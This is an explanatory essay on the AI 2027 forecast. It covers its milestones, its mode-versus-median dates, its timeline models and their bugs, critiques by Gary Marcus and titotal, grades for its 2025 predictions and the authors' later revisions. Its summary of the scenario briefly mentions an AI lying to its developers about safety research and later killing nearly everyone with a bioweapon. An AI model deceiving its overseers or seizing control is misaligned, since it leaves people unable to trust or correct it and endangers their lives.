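# Would AI milestones missed by 2027–2028 refute short AGI timelines such as AI 2027?

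## What AI 2027 forecast, and how sure its authors were

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI at least as good as people at virtually all cognitive tasks, though writers draw the line in different places. Forecasters call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines", and a short timeline puts AGI only a few years away. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed short timeline written as a story, narrated almost month by month how AI might take over the work of AI research during 2027 and leave human ability far behind by the end of that year. Whether the forecast would be refuted if 2027 and 2028 passed without these events depends first on what the authors predicted and how confident they were, and the title is a poor guide to both.

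The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. His 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, got a surprising amount right. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, forecast computing power and security. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the drafts to make them readable; AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits the content to the other four.

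Their story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents the leading AI firm. In 2025, it and its rivals sell AI agents that can order a burrito or spend half an hour researching a question, but the agents are widely mocked for bungling tasks. By early 2026, automated coding helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. China steals the company's best model in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain has AI that can do all its coding. AI takes over its research during the summer, and superintelligence exists by December. Meanwhile, the staff have caught their AI lying to them about safety research, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, according to AI Futures Project's *Summary*, outside researchers help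 build a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which leaves a small committee with power over the fate of humanity.

### The milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out four milestones, in this order:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario (race ending) | Uplift to software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Any coding task in AI research, as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers | March 2027 | 5× |
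| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | August 2027 | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250× |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000× |

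Since then the authors have mostly used slightly different labels. An automated coder (AC) exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder because the AI has to replace only the actual engineers, not thirty sped-up copies of each, as Lifland explained in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Their later test for the SAR is also looser, and is met roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By AGI, the authors now mean "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

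Uplift, in the last column, is the factor by which AI speeds up work. An uplift of 5 means a company gets as much done in one week with AI as in five weeks without it. The factor depends on the kind of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but research on algorithms only five times faster, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. Overall AI progress would speed up even less, because about half of it comes from adding more chips. In the scenario's June 2027, a tenfold uplift to algorithmic research makes overall progress about five times faster.

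The forecast of takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, uses the same numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, then shortened those times to account for the uplift from AI. For the step from SC to SAR they guessed four human years (with a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR), which shrank to about four months. For the last step, up to superintelligence, they guessed 95 human years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. Their median for the whole takeoff was about a year. If the SC arrived in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

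### The most likely year and the median

A forecaster who thinks an event could come soon, but could also take decades, has a lopsided probability distribution. In an invented example, she gives the event an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 39% over later years. Her single most likely year, the mode, is 2027. Her median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in late 2029, because the probabilities add up to 42% by the end of 2028 and 53% a year later. She can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 72% chance that the event won't happen by the end of that year.

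When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027 and his median was 2028. His median had been 2027 when the writing started, and Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published the same day as the scenario, that the team kept the old date partly because it "would be annoying to change". Lifland's medians were later, at 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI, according to the account he gave in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander put his own median in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Larsen and Dean gave no separate figures, but a note in the scenario put the authors' medians for the superhuman coder between 2028 and 2030, and their modes in 2027 or 2028.

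Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, that means about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. So no author whose numbers are on record thought 2027 would probably go as written. The end of 2028 is a harder test for Kokotajlo, whose median fell within that year, than for Lifland, whose median was two years later.

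Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario "our best guess" in its opening lines, and conceded in the foreword to the print edition that "much of this is guesswork". The team also built a role-playing exercise that starts in April 2027 of the story, and AI Futures Project said it chose that date because nothing later felt close to a robust prediction. But the distinction between mode and median did not appear at the top of the website until 22 November 2025, when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication" and that "our medians were somewhat longer".

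### The two models

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario, supports the 2027 date with two simulations of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler model extends a trend from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and where Jurkovic worked.

METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best result at 80% success was 15 minutes, by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had found horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019, and about twice as fast since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six weeks, while Lifland estimated ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond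 The Last Horizon* explains that Lifland's estimate was so high because he doubted that METR's test tasks were a good proxy for real work, and thought an AI might need an extremely long horizon on the tests to manage a few months' work in practice.

The other big choice was whether the doublings would speed up. Long projects take general skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, and someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. If AI systems pick up those skills, later doublings should come more easily than earlier ones. Lifland gave a speed-up a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In the simulation runs that included it, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

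By rough arithmetic on the forecast's inputs, that assumption moves the result more than a year earlier. Getting from 15 minutes to six working weeks takes ten doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, counting from March 2025, the last one ends around the end of 2028. If each is 10% shorter than the one before, the last one ends in the summer of 2027, and the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028, so even a requirement of ten years instead of six weeks would be met by then. The full simulation also allowed for the AI having to become fast and cheap, and for AI helping with its own development.

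The other model starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which human experts had spent up to eight hours. A curve fitted to past AI scores reached about the level of the best humans some time in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed the gaps that would remain between such an AI and an engineer at a real company, and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to close each one. Lifland allowed 18 months for handling tasks that take a person about a month, six for working without existing tests to check its code, about seven for becoming fast and cheap enough, and five and a half for gaps they hadn't thought of. The rest of his estimate covered large codebases and a few smaller items.

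These are the resulting medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% ranges in brackets. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied the last column.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

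Each forecaster's overall forecast was later than their models' results. Lifland's simulations gave 2027 and 2028, but he still forecast 2030. He explained in AI Futures Project's January 2026 post that the models might be flawed or omit something important, and that other ways of thinking about the question mostly pointed later. Critics and the authors did later find errors in the models. Schwarz, a FutureSearch forecaster and co-author of the timelines forecast, praised the other authors' work but put the median at 2033, six years after the story's central event takes place.

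For all these dates, Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no serious disruption to supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. So the forecast doesn't apply if a government halts AI development in 2027.

### Four claims in one story

Anyone who says that *AI 2027* was right or wrong has to say about what, because the scenario bundles together at least four claims:

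1. A date. An AI company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December.
2. A capability trend. AI gets steadily better at long computer tasks through 2025 and 2026, at a pace that Kokotajlo and colleagues pinned to benchmark scores. On OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, they expected 65% in mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026.
3. A feedback loop. AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The scenario has an uplift of 1.5 to algorithmic progress in early 2026 and 4 at the superhuman coder.
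4. A short takeoff. The loop is strong enough to carry AI from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. The capability trend could continue exactly as forecast and the date still slip by years, if the coder needs Lifland's ten-year horizon instead of Jurkovic's six weeks and the doublings never speed up. Or AI could make research several times faster while the remaining discoveries get harder to find at about the same rate, so that the feedback loop is real but takeoff is long. Forecasters can study the loop without committing to any date for coding. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that progress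 then more than triples.

But the claims are related. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks an early coder and a fast takeoff go together, because both depend on how much capability a company gets for a given amount of computing power and research. If coding automation comes soon, it must have needed fairly little of either, and the rest of the way to superintelligence probably will too. By the same reasoning, the later the coder arrives, the slower the takeoff one should expect.

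## The charge that missed dates discredit the forecast, and the replies

Critics have attacked the date in *AI 2027* more than its other claims. The best known is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, who thinks language models are too unreliable to lead to AGI. He made his case in two blog posts, one in May 2025, a month after the scenario came out, and one that November, when Kokotajlo had just moved his forecast later. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal instead checked the model behind the date, which can be done without waiting until 2027.

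### Marcus's case

Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, enjoyed the story but found the argument thin. *AI 2027* opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution, but he saw no references or measurements to support this, and no mention of how little AI had so far changed employment or productivity. He also complained that the scenario never explains how anyone could build its five AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Agent-2, for example, gets smarter every day by training on data that its own copies produce. Marcus agreed that such synthetic data had helped a lot in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody can check a synthetic answer about what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy, and developers of driverless cars had used synthetic data for nearly a decade without solving driving.

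This is a better objection to AGI in 2027 than to automated coding in 2027. The scenario starts with coding, where Marcus accepts that the method works, and then relies on automated researchers to solve the remaining problems.

He also thought it "inexcusable" for forecasters to ignore the field's record of broken promises. In 2012, people were promising driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 they were promising that hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models state with confidence, would be gone within months. He wrote that very few major advances go from conception to full use in half a year, yet the story depends on one such advance after another.

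To show how fast the odds shrink, he supposed that the story depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05 to the eighth power, or about 4 in 100 billion. He suggested that readers miss this because vivid stories feel likely. He had in mind an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people read about a politically active woman named Linda and judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, even though adding a detail can never make a story more probable.

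The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 5% chance per step. At 50% per step the result is 0.4%, and at 90% it is 43%. The steps also depend on each other, since a company whose AI does all its coding is much more likely to get AI that does research. The multiplication also gives the chance of the whole story, up to the point where the AI replaces humanity with tame humanlike creatures, while AGI in 2027 needs only some of the steps. The authors never thought the whole story likely. Lifland told AXRP that they had traded plausibility for detail, and recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI ends up with in the story.

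Marcus made a stronger argument when he wrote that one late step delays all the steps after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason the same way about their own medians. They pointed out that if a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance, none of them belongs in a story of the most likely events, but at least one will probably happen (a 66% chance if they are independent). Most surprises of this kind cause delay, which is one reason the median is later than the mode.

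Marcus also charged that the scenario did harm. He shared the authors' wish to slow the race between AI companies, but thought they had produced "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is near. He also thought a plot built on conflict between America and China would encourage hawks in both countries. In his November post, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he went further and wrote that America had built its national policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He believed that the White House took its cues from podcasts, and that the podcasts that promoted *AI 2027* had refused to let him rebut it.

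Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario, almost a million people visited its website within weeks, and its authors appeared on two of the podcasts Marcus named. But Marcus didn't identify a policy or an investment that would have been different without it. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted on its front page that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They had done so before the scenario came out, so investors could hear the idea from the companies.

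The authors did not shut out dissent. They sent Marcus the full draft, and he says he read a little of it, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid critics who found mistakes. They also offered bets, and one sceptic, Diego Basch, bet $100 at even odds that there will be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. None of this answers Marcus's complaint about the podcasts, which the authors don't run.

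### The reply about the date

Marcus announced the postponement more than 13 months before 2027 began. Kokotajlo had only changed his forecast, and by less than the announcement suggested. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecast that month was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", compared with a median of 2028 in April. A median of 2030 implies roughly even odds of AGI by then, not that AGI probably won't come this decade.

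The authors had also said from the start that the scenario's dates were earlier than their median forecasts. A commenter on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quoted the first footnote on the original front page, which said that the scenario "depicts something like our mode". In May, Marcus himself had called the timelines appendix thoughtful, with "a decent argument" that a superhuman coder might arrive by 2027, and observed that all its forecasters allowed for a much later date, even after 2050. He therefore had little reason to treat a later forecast as a broken promise.

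Newspapers made similar mistakes in January 2026, after the authors published a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened with an expert who had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". AI Futures Project listed the errors it had found in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and elsewhere. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, so part of the apparent delay was just the gap between two statistics. Others took the dates on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's settings, which gave later dates. The graphs were labelled as using Lifland's settings, but the authors switched the default to Kokotajlo's anyway, and admitted that they hadn't made their old medians or new mode easy to find.

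The mix-up persisted in October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The authors had since moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), and slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

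Marcus has not softened his position. In September 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argued that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation worse. By November the headlines had shifted, and *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. In December, Marcus told a technology summit in Dubai that AGI will not arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. This prediction can be checked against events, unlike the claim that the authors had postponed their scenario.

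### The title

The distinction between mode and median is a weaker reply to complaints about the title "AI 2027". According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry that he had been misled when Kokotajlo's forecast changed in November 2025. Anyone who had judged the forecast by its title alone could easily feel the same.

In their defence, besides writing a footnote, the authors called the story "one of many possible futures" and compared their task to predicting the course of a third world war. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look overconfident. But the same front page said "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and most of a million visitors will not have opened the first footnote. The timelines appendix had no explicit warning that it relied on guesswork until titotal criticised it. Lifland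 had hesitated to add one because he feared that people outside forecasting would decide the work was useless, though he wondered whether this was just a convenient reason to leave the page as it was.

Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, disliked the title "AI 2027" and thought the authors would lose credibility once 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained in time. In the team's survey on titles, Kokotajlo had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, to match his 2021 post about 2026, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". Another participant in the discussion told him not to worry, because nobody would mind the title if AI looked transformative by the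 end of 2027, and "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped him if it didn't.

That may be right about the authors' reputation, but it doesn't excuse the title. Lifland granted on AXRP that the title had made people focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 wasn't the median forecast. He still thinks the attention did good, because many readers came away believing that AGI could arrive soon. The authors got that attention partly by putting a year in the title, so they share the blame when readers mistake the year for the prediction.

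### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the code and reasoning behind the superhuman coder forecast. If the criticisms are right, the model gave weak support for a 2027 date, even if a superhuman coder is built that year.

The main target was the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months. The next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

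5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

After 50 months the AI can do tasks of any length. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula at all, and it makes surprisingly little difference to when the AI reaches any given level on the way. Here is how long it takes to get to tasks of six working weeks from two very different starting points:

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 5 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
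|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 230 months | just under 50 months |

In the forecast's model, an AI that can barely do anything is less than a year and a half behind one that can do 15 minutes of work. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already tried a task length of 15 nanoseconds in the published code, which still gave a median of 2035. He joked that the forecast would predict AGI within a few years from "a sloth with an abacus".

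Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted building this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said that nobody should apply it to a sloth. In December 2025 they replied more fully that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling slower. This answers the sloth objection because, in the example above, an AI would need about 180 years to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes if each earlier doubling took correspondingly longer.

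It doesn't explain why the figure should be 10%, or why the speed-up should have started by 2025. The original model treated the 10% as certain, though few other numbers mattered as much. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, which fit almost equally well. The time horizon became infinite by 2030 on one curve and was still only a few months on the other. AI Futures Project liked this demonstration and agreed that people can draw many different curves through the same points.

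So the case for acceleration has to rest on something other than the data. The authors mainly argue that an AI better than people at every task, however long, has an infinite time horizon by definition. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than steady doubling if such an AI is ever to exist. This is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but it does little to show when. titotal also objected that, on the forecast's own numbers, AI would go from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks, too short a time for much new computing power or data to arrive. Lifland replied that by then there would be almost no new skills left to learn.

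The forecasters moved further from their critic on this point. Lifland gave acceleration a 45% chance in the original forecast and gives it about 90% in the newer model. He checked his intuitions by estimating how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. His estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last for jumps from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier for jumps from weeks to years. He told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations.

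titotal also found a plain bug. The simulation speeds up research as AI improves, from a factor of 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1.87. When titotal ran the code backwards, the factor for 2022 came out at about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. Fixing the bug moved the model's median nine months later. With Johnson's corrections and a few of the authors' own, the median on Lifland's settings went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

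The second model, based on gaps between benchmarks and real work, had a different problem. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks. The authors estimated that date by fitting a curve to past scores, which required guessing the highest score AI could ever get. They tried only guesses above the best human level, so the curve was bound to pass that level eventually. The fit put the date between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation didn't use it. Lifland instead entered his own range, from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first accused the authors of leaving this out of the write-up, then withdrew the charge when they pointed to the table where it appeared. AI Futures Project agreed that the explanation was unclear and rewrote it, but defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. That seems reasonable for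 a forecast, though it means the step that looked most like data analysis was mostly opinion.

The last issue is a graph of rising time horizons, which the authors published on the website and on social media. When OpenAI's newest models landed near its curve, Alexander and Kokotajlo presented the result as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". But the curve hadn't come from the forecasting model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, where the model used 10%, and the authors later discovered that a bug had stopped the curve from matching even the caption. They apologised and published a corrected version. They also noted that the mistaken curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical path to a coder in March 2027, so the new results would have looked even better against the real model. This is a fair defence of the claim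 that the evidence favoured the forecast, but, as they conceded, the results mostly showed that doublings were fast and gave little evidence about whether they were getting faster.

### Whether to act on a flawed model

The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They still reject titotal's broader conclusion that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. titotal advised looking for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

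Mowshowitz accepted many of the technical points, including the complaint that the model treated too many of its inputs as certain, but thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. People have to make decisions now, and "you don't get to punt the decisions" until someone builds a better model. Lifland gives the example of a student deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. If she ignores AGI because it is too speculative, she is in effect assuming that it is far away. Another reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, similarly argued that titotal was careful about the technical questions but much too confident about the philosophical ones.

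Mowshowitz is right that ignoring the question is also a bet, but his argument supports using rough numbers in general and would apply equally to a model that gave 2035. How far we should trust this model depends on how much its answer changes when someone checks it, and the answer changed by more than two years. Lifland had allowed for a change like that when he put his own forecast at 2030, and the corrections brought the simpler model to within a few months of his date.

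## How the predictions have fared, and how the authors revised their dates

Kokotajlo wrote his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly expected language models to start reasoning through problems step by step, and companies to spend heavily on apps built around these models that didn't quite work. But AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

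The accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 post is a good reason to listen to him about trends, but not much of a reason to trust him about takeoff. In 2021 he was extending trends that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic already found believable. *AI 2027* also extends trends for its first two years, but then AI takes over AI research, which has no precedent to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than the 2021 post, and said it would be a huge achievement if it looked as accurate in 2029 as the earlier post did in 2025.

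### The grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. They expressed each result as a percentage of the predicted pace of progress, and the average across categories was roughly 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75%, but they considered this a worse guide. If progress continued at 65%, the takeoff that the scenario puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushed their estimate back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

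Among the benchmarks, progress fell furthest short of the prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a survey about 2025 also overestimated progress, expecting 88% by the end of the year, when the best score was 81%.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, exceeding the $18 billion predicted for the leading company, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Revenue growth has since accelerated. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

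In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. The two grades aren't directly comparable because the authors had dropped their mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed one for SWE-bench. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The authors thought the story's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. They thought the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", had not, because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority. The scenario was about right on China's lag, putting it at six months, while one analysis put it at four. The authors also graded the scenario's security prediction a probable miss, since Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet secure themselves against their own AI agents.

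Uplift to AI research had the lowest grade in February, at 17% of the predicted pace. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, objected that uplift is the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% average mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centres. He is right about its importance, because the feedback loop depends on uplift.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was misleading. They had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. By their estimates, this uplift had risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower level. If so, the feedback loop would start late by some fixed period, whereas real progress at 17% of the predicted speed would move the events of March 2027 to about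 2036. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade is based on a comparison of two guesses.

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly. *AI 2027*, like the company heads, was too optimistic in its predictions for 2025.

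### From time horizons to uplift

METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, was the main evidence behind the original date. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared growth in the horizon at 80% success with a central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, based on their April 2025 model. The horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of that path, which put it on schedule. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, but that curve was mistaken, so the first comparison is the better test of the model.

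The trend has become steeper. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) calculated that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought that AI might already manage eight-hour tasks at 50% success by then, but it couldn't. After METR later added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones, its estimate of the growth rate rose. *METR Time Horizons* put the new rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power.

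AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and not because of any measurement. At a steady four months per doubling, this change alone moves his date for an automated coder about six months earlier.

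By then the larger doubt was whether the tests resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from other benchmark scores that the best models had reached a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success by September 2026. Using data OpenAI and Google had published on their staff's use of AI, he estimated that the real horizon was about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, or 1/133 and 1/177 as long. When he compares the same models, the gap shrinks to factors of 33 and 41. He attributes the gap to the tests, which have to consist of tidy tasks that a computer can grade.

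The gap is real, but the twelve-minute figure probably understates the agents' ability. OpenAI also reported that in October its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. So their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and something besides length must cause many of the failures. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth are, no AI could reach 80% success at any length.

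*AI 2027* had already moved away from time horizons in August, because it was unclear what horizon, if any, would be enough for an automated coder, and because people still disagreed about whether the doublings would speed up.

They now prefer to extrapolate the uplift that AI gives to coding. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assume the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at about 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With the doubling time of three and a half months that the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would arrive in November 2027.

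The weak point is the starting figure of 2. A METR study of programmers had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average of 4. METR (2026) thought an earlier survey, cited in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk, given its sample size, its wording, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, and said that believing in one would mean radically shorter timelines. The authors have replaced a careful measurement of something that may not matter with a rough guess about a quantity that does. That seems like the right choice, but it makes the forecast depend heavily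 on what people inside the companies report.

### Later, then earlier

The table combines the record of past forecasts that AI Futures Project published in January 2026 with the three updates since. The dates are medians except in the last two rows. The milestones vary between rows, so an earlier date in a later row doesn't always mean the forecast moved.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
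|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | (starting point) |
| July 2025 | AGI | no new figure | 2033 | Corrections to the model; a trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | no new figure | Greenblatt's account of progress in 2025 |
| November 2025 | AGI | around 2030 | 2035 | Events running behind the scenario; early results from a new model |
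| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster doublings; better coding agents |
| April 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | about 1.5 years earlier than in January | about 1.5 years earlier than in January | As above |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | no figure given | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
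| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028, across the authors | as for Kokotajlo | METR's report on Anthropic |

Since August 2026 the authors have assumed in their forecasts that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before.

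Marcus treated the 2025 revisions as a familiar pattern in which the predicted event always stays a few years away. But the two forecasters moved their dates earlier within five months of his post, which doesn't fit that pattern. Still, Lifland's median for AGI moved four years later in nine months before it reversed, so no single figure in the table, including the latest ones, deserves much weight.

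### METR's report on Anthropic

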